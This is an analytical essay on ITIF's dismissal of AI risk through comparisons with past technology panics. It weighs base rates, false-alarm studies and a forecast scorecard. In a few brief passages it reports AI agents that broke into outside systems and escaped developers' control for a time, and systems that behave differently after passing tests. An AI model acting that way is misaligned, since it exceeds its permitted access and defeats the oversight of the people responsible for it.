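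ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* disputes that machinery or greedy employers caused the stagnation. It cites research in *Oxford Economic Papers* which found that labour's share of national income changed little between 1820 and 1870, so capitalists can't have been taking most of the gains. It also mentions debt from the Napoleonic Wars, repeated bad harvests, and older estimates that tended to overstate how fast the economy grew. The World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014) had argued that the Luddites were victims of a temporary combination of rising prices and falling wages, and that they blamed the machines for it.

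This is ITIF's best historical argument. If the whole economy was growing slowly and food was expensive, average wages would have stagnated even with generous employers. Nicholas Crafts, the economic historian whose study ITIF cites, also explains how pay could keep its share of income while workers felt no richer. The goods they made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought, so wages could keep up with output and still fall behind the cost of living.

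But ITIF's figures for that share begin in 1820, so they don't cover 1811, and an average can hide the losses of the workers hurt most. The earnings of handloom weavers fell by more than half between the early 1800s and the 1820s. Lewis Perelman, who wrote the ACM Ubiquity post against the award, quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who said that often the people hurt most had made an effort to acquire a valuable skill and then found it suddenly worth little. Krugman was commenting on a petition in which workers asked how men "thrown out of employ" were to provide for their families, a question ITIF's figures don't address.

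Outside the awards, Atkinson is more sympathetic to people who lose out from innovation. ITIF's notice of the 2014 awards listed, among the neo-Luddites' failings, that they want "losers from innovation" to be few. Yet in *Don't Fear AI*, an essay for the European Investment Bank, Atkinson (2019) admits that coming automation will be hard on individual workers, especially poor ones. He cites a White House estimate that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. He wants governments to help people adjust, which is also an attempt to keep the losers few.

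The argument that AI will make later generations richer works much better against worries about jobs than against the warning that won the 2015 award, which was that AI could wipe out humanity. The history of the Luddites doesn't help Musk much either. It shows that people can have good reasons to fight a machine, but Musk, like the Yorkshire mill owners, was on the other side of that kind of fight. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, calls him "a capitalist, a technologist, an industrialist".

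### Whether all innovation is good

Perelman objected more generally that ITIF presumed all innovation is good and anyone who questions it deserves contempt. He argued that if innovation counts as good whatever it does, then terrorist and criminal networks are among the world's leading innovators. He asked whether it was Luddite to support the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

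The Montreal Protocol is a good example. Governments restricted a useful technology because of a harm that would have taken decades to undo, and industry found substitutes. But Perelman overstates ITIF's position. ITIF tells governments to assume that a technology is good until harm appears, and evidence can overturn that assumption, as it did with ozone. It still matters how much evidence ITIF would want, because the treaty's supporters acted before the science was complete.

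He shared some of ITIF's irritation. He considered many scares about genetically modified food and vaccines bogus, and thought the honest response was to point out the errors. He compared the Luddite Award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful public spending. Those awards often went to government-funded science. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, thought they made people less willing to take risks because they feared public humiliation. If ITIF is right that careless public words can discourage research, it should also worry that a mock prize could discourage people who study AI safety.

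Andrew Maynard, who studies technological risk at Arizona State University, replied with better humour. His article for The Conversation, *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in*, offered to share the label. The reprint, *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (Maynard, 2015), drew the distinction that most of the critics relied on, that voicing concerns "isn't the same as smashing the latest technology". In a commentary for WBUR, Julie Wittes Schlack went further, claiming that caution produces innovation because doubts about nuclear power kept research into renewable energy alive. This is plausible, but she also says that nuclear power has proved neither safe nor cheap. It is often expensive, but it has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. In countries that burned coal instead, caution led to more deaths, the kind of harm ITIF accuses its opponents of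 ignoring.

Loeb suspected that ITIF's real quarrel was with government regulation, and that it attacked Luddites because they were an easier target. The lists of nominees largely support him, since most entries concern a law or somebody who wanted one. But ITIF had good reasons for some of its choices. For example, the states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers were protecting car dealers, and people who aren't free-market ideologues can object to that too.

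Loeb, Perelman and the Luddites all think people who will live with a technology should have a say in how others use it, before the harm is done. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist on ITIF's panel, took a similar view of his own field. "You cannot leave this up to the AI researchers", he said, according to InsideSources. ITIF usually answers that customers decide by choosing whether to buy a product, which gives a say to people who buy cheap stockings but not to those who used to make good ones.

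### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about superintelligence but do not treat the people who fear it as victims of a panic. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe the fear as part of a coherent worldview and set out a rival one. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

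Narayanan and Kapoor reach this view by separating steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a new method, companies build products with it, and then people and institutions learn to use the products, which is usually the slowest step. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took decades. Adoption is even slower in medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a widely used program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals relied on it.

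Atkinson had made a similar argument in 2019. He wrote that past technologies took at least thirty years after their introduction to reach near-full use, because early versions are poor, owners keep expensive old equipment, and most organisations wait for others to go first. He says the push-button lift dates from 1923, but it took until 1990 for most American lift operators' jobs to disappear.

The two sides therefore agree on a good deal of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a small group, expect most jobs to change before they disappear, and regard AI as a tool that people can and should control. They could endorse much of what Castro has written against pauses and bans.

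But their reasons differ, and the difference matters if AI improves quickly. Atkinson's argument relied on AI itself improving slowly. In 2016 he said that chips were no longer improving so fast and that AI was narrow, and in 2019 he wrote that for the near future machines able to mimic the human brain would exist only in Hollywood scripts. Every surprising advance weakens his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid advances in the laboratory, because they think the delay comes afterwards, as hospitals, courts and offices adopt the technology.

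Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a safeguard that was missing from Atkinson's claim that nobody would build an unsafe machine. They argue that an organisation will try a system on less important decisions long before trusting it with important ones, and that a machine that takes orders too literally will fail at that stage. This plausibly explains how a bank or a hospital would find a bad product. It works less well for a system that behaves differently once it has passed the tests, or that does damage during testing, as some AI agents did in the summer of 2026. And a criminal who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for a cautious institution to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that the best place to stop an attack is usually at the target, for example with an email filter that catches fraud.

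They disagree with ITIF most clearly about harms short of catastrophe. They list entrenched bias, mass surveillance, heavy job losses in particular occupations and worse working conditions among the serious risks. Atkinson's 2016 list of myths covers many of the same harms. They want governments to build what they call resilience by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences, because these measures help whether or not superintelligence is possible. ITIF's Omaar came close to this position in 2025 when she praised parts of California's law, but Grady and Castro's advice to wait until the public calms down conflicts with it.

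Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Russell about what to do with an unknown probability. They think nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction from AI, so governments shouldn't base drastic restrictions on such estimates. Russell could accept that and still say that an unknown chance isn't necessarily small, and that research on controlling AI isn't a drastic restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with him about the research.

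### Where ITIF and its critics part

These disagreements remain after the insults and misreadings are out of the way:

- ITIF wants evidence of harm before governments restrict a technology. Russell and Tegmark want researchers to know how to control very capable machines before anyone builds them.
- ITIF thinks frightening talk is the greater threat to AI research, while Russell and Tegmark think a visible accident is.
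- Atkinson treated human-level AI as too distant to worry about. Russell and Tegmark thought the date uncertain and the safety work slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the date matters less than how fast institutions put AI to use.
- ITIF judges a technology by what it does for living standards in the long run. The Luddites' defenders also ask who loses in the meantime, and whether those people had any say.
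- Atkinson expected commercial good sense to keep machines safe. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on gradual adoption and deliberate oversight, and Russell regards control as a technical problem that nobody has solved.

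## Do past false alarms show that a new warning is false?

ITIF's history of tech panics is relevant to AI only through the inference that, because past fears of novels, records and films proved unfounded, the fear of AI is probably unfounded too. This argument is persuasive partly because people can follow it without learning anything about AI, which should also make them a little suspicious of it.

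### The argument from base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. Forecasters usually do better if they start from the base rate and then look at the details of the case. For example, a doctor who sees a positive test for a very rare disease should remember that most such results come from healthy people. By the same reasoning, ITIF can argue that if only a few of the last hundred alarms about new technology came true, a legislator who hears another should start by expecting it to be false, and the people raising it need better evidence than a frightening story.

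This is good advice, and people who raise alarms often ignore it. It also gives some support to Grady and Castro's rule that alarmists always say "this time is different". If people say this about every new technology, a legislator learns nothing from hearing it again. But if people say it about both true and false warnings, it isn't evidence against a warning either. ITIF can use its rule to dismiss the phrase, but it still has to answer the reasons people give for thinking AI is different.

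Optimists also say that this time is different. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff titled their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* because, before one crash after another, investors and officials had argued that the old dangers no longer applied.

### How much a warning tells you

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that 1 percent of new technologies are catastrophic, that people raise the alarm about 95 percent of those, and that they also raise it about 30 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 are catastrophic and 95 of them attract warnings. The other 9,900 attract 2,970 warnings. That makes 3,065 alarms, of which 95 are true:

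P(catastrophe given a warning) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.031

About 97 percent of the alarms are false, so they could fill a long book. Yet a warning raises the estimated chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If nobody warned about the technology, the chance is only 5 in 6,935, or about 0.07 percent. A new alarm can deserve attention even if most alarms are false, because a 3 percent chance of a very large loss can justify considerable expense.

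The result depends heavily on how often people raise the alarm about harmless technologies. If they do so for only 5 percent of them, a warning means a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. If they do so for about 90 percent, the chance is barely above the 1 percent we started with. ITIF's histories do support a high rate, because they show how easily scares start.

But a record of false alarms can show at most that warnings are worthless as evidence, which would leave the chance of catastrophe at the same 1 percent as before anyone gave a warning. The chance would fall below that only if people were more likely to warn about a harmless technology than about a dangerous one, which nobody claims. To show that a technology is probably safe, ITIF has to show that the base rate of catastrophe is low, using evidence of what technologies have done rather than what people said about them.

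### Leaded petrol and the choice of cases

ITIF chose its histories to illustrate a cycle that ends in calm, and the three that Grady and Castro tell in full are about things nearly everyone now enjoys. Histories chosen this way are a poor sample for estimating how often warnings come true.

Some past warnings proved correct. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999, after the dust had killed many thousands of people.

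Leaded petrol is a worse problem for ITIF's theory because it fits the curve well. American garages began selling it in 1923 because its lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", and several cities and states banned it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public too slowly for anyone to notice. But a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and drivers forgot the controversy.

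An observer in 1950 would have placed leaded petrol in ITIF's Moving On stage. The public had feared it, then used it daily for a generation without noticing any harm. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

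ITIF thinks fear fades because people use a technology and find it harmless. This reasoning works when using the technology would reveal the harm. A family with a radio can see whether the children still do their homework. But a driver couldn't see lead from gasoline lowering his children's test scores, and an asbestos worker might not fall ill for thirty years. People who use a chatbot every day learn whether it is useful, but not whether anyone could control a far more capable system.

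The European Environment Agency published an earlier volume of *Late lessons* in 2001, with 14 case studies. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists them, from asbestos and benzene to mad cow disease. The editors chose hazards that authorities had been slow to act on, so these cases aren't a fair sample of warnings either.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner tried to supply such cases in their 2013 chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

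They first searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. A few critics of regulation supplied most of the list. They then compared each case with the scientific evidence, looking first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and finally in the journals. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity didn't pose it.

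A count of the cases in their list gives these totals:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
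| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only four of the 88 qualified as false positives. The other three were a cancer label for the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to permit irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize as a precaution against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. The result is impressive because people who thought the alarms were false had compiled most of the list. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that authorities missed.

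That conclusion is too strong, partly because of how Hansen and Tickner define a false alarm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Most people would call this a false alarm, and a harmful one. Hansen and Tickner don't count it, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. A commentary from Cambridge Network objects to this part of the definition, which would also exclude much of the fear of novels. Hansen and Tickner measured how often governments overreact, whereas ITIF's theory is mainly about how often the public does.

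The 28 "real" risks are also disputed. Hansen and Tickner developed their method in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real "even when no real or potential harm has actually been demonstrated", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as true values. He has a point, since the 2013 list still counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider the flavouring safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

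The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. If we count only the real risks and the regulatory false positives, 4 of 32 alarms were false, or about 13 percent. If we add the 11 alarms that no regulator acted on and treat them all as false, the share is 15 of 43, or 35 percent. Treating all 11 as false favors the critics, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker went bankrupt under thousands of injury claims. If Cox's criticism also removed half of the real risks from the count, the share would be 15 of 29, or about 52 percent. We therefore can't tell from the study whether most warnings are false, but it shows that critics of regulation can be quite wrong about which alarms were false.

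### Swine flu and the price of a false alarm

Acting on a false alarm can also be costly, as the swine flu case shows. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and asked Congress for $135 million.

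The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3.5 percent chance of another such pandemic would have been enough to justify the budget on financial grounds alone. Ford's advisers had reason to think the chance was higher, because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

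The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after vaccinating 40 million people, because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The programme cost more than $200 million, including lawsuits and compensation.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew at the time, and they are probably right. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have saved money and lives if the alarm was false, though it might have been too slow in a real pandemic. ITIF's worry about overreaction is well founded here, because stakes that justify doing something don't justify every measure that frightened people propose.

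### Harm that people prevented

When people act on a correct warning, the harm may never arrive, and the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which production had kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

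In the real world the ozone layer is slowly recovering, and most people have never noticed any harm. A chart of public concern about ozone would show a rise, a peak and a long decline, like ITIF's curve. By 1994 the book *Eco-Sanity* was already treating ozone depletion as an overblown scare. Hansen and Tickner took the example from that book for their list, but they classified it as a real risk.

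ITIF could fairly object that this reasoning can protect any warning from refutation, because alarmists can claim they were right if disaster strikes and that they prevented it if it doesn't. So a claim to have prevented harm needs evidence beyond the fact that the harm didn't happen. The ozone warning has such evidence, because scientists measured both the loss of ozone and the chlorine that caused it.

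The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency considered the bug a possible false positive for later study. Little also went wrong in countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, so some of the money was probably wasted. But not all of it was wasted, because those countries used software that American companies had already repaired.

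Comic books are a clearer false alarm. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and legislators restricted their content. Orben (2020) points out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that adolescent aggression remained a major problem. If comics had been one of its main causes, the restrictions should have reduced it noticeably, so acting on the warning helped to show that it was wrong.

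### Which past fears resemble the fear of AI

The reliability of a base rate depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a given way. Grady and Castro defend their choice of reference class by naming three traits that generative AI shares with books, records and films: each has many uses, offers the public a new type of content, and makes content cheaper and so more widely available.

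These three traits make the comparison with cheap novels a good one for many worries about ChatGPT, such as the worry that cheap machine-written text will corrupt the young or put artists out of work. But Russell and Bostrom worry about superintelligence for reasons unrelated to these traits, so their concern doesn't depend on how cheaply such a machine writes.

Fears about novels and films also concern a different kind of harm from an accident that kills millions. Critics thought that readers and viewers would become lazy, immoral or violent. Such harm would come gradually, parents and courts could respond along the way, and part of the quarrel was about taste. A society that had misjudged the effects of novels could have changed its mind. Even if a hundred such fears were wrong, we would learn little from them about the chance of such an accident.

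Failed predictions of mass death would support ITIF's case better than the jukebox does. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine killed far fewer. In 2008 some people feared that a new particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Grady and Castro use neither example. Ehrlich's prediction needs care as an example, because new crop varieties prevented some of the famine he expected.

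The more closely we require past technologies to resemble advanced AI, the fewer cases we have. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are perhaps the nearest, since scientists who understood them warned that they could kill enormous numbers of people. But two or three technologies are too few for a good base rate of false alarms, and nobody can say that the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses has passed.

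### What twenty safe technologies would prove

Suppose ITIF found twenty past technologies that were comparable to advanced AI, and none had caused a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance that all twenty would avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record would rule out only a risk above about 14 percent for the next technology.

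It would take 299 safe technologies to bring that limit below 1 percent. The three histories that Grady and Castro tell in full would leave it at 63 percent. We have good reason to think the risk is far lower, but that reason comes from other knowledge, not from those three histories. The calculation also overstates how much the record shows, because it assumes that the cases are comparable and independent. If later technologies are more powerful than earlier ones, the early ones are weaker evidence about the next.

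Human extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record it. If the inhabitants of each of a thousand planets invented twenty technologies, and every technology had a 14 percent chance of killing everybody on its planet, about fifty planets would survive. Historians on those fifty would see the same perfect safety record as historians on planets where technology is harmless. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

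Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Some reply that a person is more likely to find herself alive on a safer planet, so survival is some evidence of safety. Disasters short of extinction also leave witnesses, so it is modestly reassuring that no technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity. "It has never happened before" is a weak argument against extinction, but the missing record isn't evidence that extinction is likely.

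### Orben's cycle

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, noticed the same pattern as ITIF but drew a different lesson from it. She had studied social media for four years when she came across a 1941 paper by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician. Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben felt she could have replaced "radio" with "social media" and published the paper again.

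She named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. In it, a popular new technology first makes people anxious, especially about children. Politicians then promise action, which is easier than dealing with poverty or cuts to health services, and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they can say anything useful, another technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

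In Orben's account, people stop worrying about radio, comics or television because they move on to worrying about something newer, as Thierer had also suspected, and not because evidence calms them. If so, the later calm is very weak evidence about whether the fears were sound.

Orben also wants governments to act earlier. She relies on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Grady and Castro advise governments not to regulate generative AI until the public has absorbed it, but by Orben's reasoning governments would then have the least power to change it. She expects that it is "just a matter of time" before some harmful technology comes along.

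Orben is wary of the precautionary principle because she thinks it could hold back useful technology. She suggests that a "science court" of experts could recommend rules before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results so that governments can correct mistakes. She also wants scientists to share data and ask narrower questions, such as how one feature affects one group of people over a specified period.

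Orben talked to Atkinson about her work in a September 2020 episode of ITIF's podcast, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020). He compared her cycle with ITIF's. When his co-host suggested that the cycle leads to over-regulation, Orben said that the cycle was natural and couldn't be stopped, and that policymakers should fund research before the public becomes worried. She suggested gathering data on virtual reality straight away, in case people became concerned three years later. Atkinson seemed to like this, and described it as "a precautionary principle of getting a lot of data".

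That is a sensible compromise, and it would have suited the January 2015 open letter, whose signatories asked for research on AI safety. But Orben's cases mostly concern children's wellbeing, where researchers can use surveys to find harm while it is still small. Early data would help less with a catastrophe that gave few signs beforehand.

### The argument from motive

Grady and Castro argue that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts grants and sells books. Orben describes similar incentives among researchers. She told ITIF that studies finding no effect of social media are harder to publish, that some researchers don't bother to submit them, and that journalists are less likely to report them. So the evidence the public sees is biased towards harm. This is a stronger point than an accusation against any single person, because the bias can arise even if every researcher is honest.

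People can also have motives to deny danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products. They think industry groups and think tanks have done this deliberately. ITIF itself receives money from technology companies.

Motive matters because it affects how much we can learn from what someone says. If a person would raise the alarm whether or not a technology was dangerous, we learn nothing from their alarm. The same is true of a person who would always offer reassurance. In either case, the right response is to ignore the testimony and look at the evidence. An opponent's bad motive is no reason to believe the opposite of what he says, since what he says doesn't change how dangerous the technology is.

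For decades the leading American authority on the safety of leaded petrol was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Kehoe thought the lead in people's bodies was mostly natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that it was about a hundred times the natural level. Oil companies had helped to pay for Patterson's earlier research, so anyone judging by funding alone would have expected him to take their side. Measurements of lead in old ice and in the oceans showed that Patterson was right. A person's record of forecasts is also a better guide than their funding, and some of those who warn about AI have made forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

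### Evidence that would make the inference sound

To turn its histories into a base rate, ITIF would need a list of warnings compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out. A researcher could collect every prediction of mass death from a new technology in certain newspapers and parliamentary debates over, say, a century. People with no stake in the result would then decide which harms occurred, which ones somebody prevented, and which would never have happened anyway. They would have to separate moral fears from fears of physical disaster, and experts' warnings from those of people who knew little about the technology. No such study appears to exist. If one found several hundred comparable warnings and almost no real dangers among them, ITIF would have a serious argument for giving a new warning a low starting probability.

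Even then, evidence about AI itself could outweigh the base rate. Grady and Castro give this kind of direct evidence for violent video games, citing research that found only very small effects on minor aggressive behaviour, averaging between 0.4 and 3.2 percent. This research is a much better reason to stop worrying about video games than the fact that people once worried about novels.

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone. No explosive had ever done so, but his colleagues didn't rely on that record. They calculated whether burning nitrogen would release energy faster than it lost it. In 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reported that the reaction would die out, with a margin of safety. If ITIF could give a comparable argument that people will stay in control of very capable AI, it wouldn't need to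 cite past alarms about novels.

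## Whose forecasts about AI came true

Nobody has produced a calculation like Teller's for advanced AI, so we have to judge the warnings partly by the track records of the people who make them and the people who dismiss them. Both sides have been making forecasts for long enough that many can now be checked.

The table marks a claim right or wrong if its date has passed or the evidence is already clear, and undecided otherwise. This rule is harder on forecasters who gave dates, because those who gave none can't be marked wrong for missing one. The claims are also well-known ones rather than a random sample, so adding up the verdicts wouldn't show who forecasts better.

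| Who | Claim | Made | Outcome by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Alarm will erode support for AI | 2015–16 | Yearly investment grew about 23-fold in ten years | Wrong |
| ITIF | Fully autonomous machines are "more like a century than a decade" away | 2015 | A decade has passed, a century hasn't | Undecided |
| ITIF | AI will stay narrow | 2016 | Single models write, program and solve new mathematical problems | Wrong |
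| ITIF | We'll be lucky to get a machine that can make a sandwich | 2016 | Robots do it in demonstrations, rarely in homes | Undecided |
| ITIF | Machines will stay under human control, because nobody will build unsafe ones | 2016 | Some AI agents broke into outside systems before people stopped them | Undecided, but weaker |
| ITIF | AI won't change total employment | 2016 | No large losses in overall data | Right so far |
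| ITIF's Center | Chatbots only "parrot" and haven't learned chemistry | 2023 | Models solve unfamiliar problems and outscore chemists on a test | Wrong |
| ITIF's Center | Linking a chatbot to a suicide repeats the panic over novels | 2023 | Families sued and two companies settled | Wrong as a dismissal, cause undecided |
| Yudkowsky | The Singularity will come by 2021 | 1996 | It didn't | Wrong |
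| Musk | Something "seriously dangerous" will happen within ten years at most | 2014 | Nothing on that scale by 2024 | Wrong |
| Hinton | AI will outdo radiologists within five years | 2016 | Hospitals still need radiologists | Wrong |
| Pause letter | Developers can't reliably control their systems | 2023 | Several lost control of agents for a time | Right, on a small scale |
| Various | AI fakes will throw the 2024 elections into chaos | 2023–24 | Few fakes mattered | Wrong |
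| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | AI may let many more people carry out biological attacks in two to three years | 2023 | No such attack, and a trial with 2025 models found no significant help | Undecided |
| Vinod Khosla, an investor | AI will be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs within ten years | 2023 | Due in 2033 | Undecided |
| Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | It beat people at many tasks but not at all of them | Wrong |

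### The money that was supposed to dry up

ITIF's clearest failure was its forecast about funding. It warned that doomsday talk would make AI lose the support of investors and the public, and Atkinson saw "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard its progress". The talk continued, but worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $25.4 billion in 2015 to $581.7 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

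The 2025 total includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company but don't necessarily fund new research. Without them, the 2025 figure is still more than fourteen times the entire 2015 total.

American public spending on AI grew faster still, from a much smaller base. Federal contracts and grants for AI rose from about $0.12 billion in 2015 to $5.85 billion in 2024, based on the differences between Stanford HAI's cumulative totals for successive years. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since researchers seeking grants in 2024 had an incentive to call their projects AI.

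ITIF's theory best fits 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out and corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth, to $201 billion. But investment had already fallen by 30 percent in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and rising interest rates were hurting technology companies generally. Investment was back at its 2022 level by 2024, and it more than doubled in 2025.

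ITIF could still argue that investment would have grown even more if nobody had frightened the public. Nobody can rule this out, but it's a much weaker claim than Atkinson's in 2015. To support it, ITIF would need an example of an investor or agency that held back out of fear of an apocalypse.

Russell and Tegmark correctly replied to ITIF in 2015 that investment in AI was at a record. Stanford HAI's total for 2013 was $14.6 billion, and it rose in each of the next two years. But they also described OpenAI's launch as a "billion-dollar investment" and arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. This proved too generous because most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

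OpenAI is also awkward for ITIF's theory because Atkinson had assumed that fear would reduce funding for AI. Musk and his co-founders said they wanted to make sure that advanced AI would benefit everyone, so worry about the technology helped to create one of the companies that advanced it fastest. The Kurzweil Library noticed at the time that ITIF's nomination statement left OpenAI out.

Adoption didn't suffer much either. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. The United States is an exception, ranking 24th at 28.3 percent despite leading the world in investment. ITIF might blame alarmism for this, but alarmism would then have to have deterred Americans far more than people in Singapore,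 where the figure is 61 percent.

ITIF has a slightly better case on regulation. Stanford HAI counts one AI-related federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025. But many of the policymakers Atkinson feared would hold AI back were trying to speed it up, and the 2025 count includes orders to remove barriers to AI, build data centres quickly and promote American AI abroad.

### General models and the sandwich

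Atkinson was right that virtually all AI was narrow in 2016. But he was wrong to expect it to stay that way and to assure readers that even major advances were "highly unlikely" to produce a machine with human adaptability.

By 2023 a single model could translate, write computer code and answer questions on law or medicine. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The organisers set new problems every year, so the systems couldn't have looked up the answers.

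An AI system can be general without being equally good at everything. In early 2025 the research group METR tested experienced programmers on their own projects, with and without AI tools. According to Stanford HAI, the AI made them 19 percent slower, and they didn't notice. This would have been good evidence for Atkinson's general scepticism if it had lasted. But METR had trouble repeating the trial because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and METR thought the tools were probably speeding them up by late 2025.

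Atkinson's joke about a robot making a sandwich, taken literally, has held up better than the forecast it accompanied. Robots have been able to prepare simple food under controlled conditions for years, and two of them made pancakes at a Munich university in 2011, well before the joke. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes general-purpose software for robots, has shown one making a peanut butter sandwich. Stanford HAI reports that the company raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion. But a company's own demonstration is far from a robot that can find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen and make a sandwich there, and very few households have anything like that.

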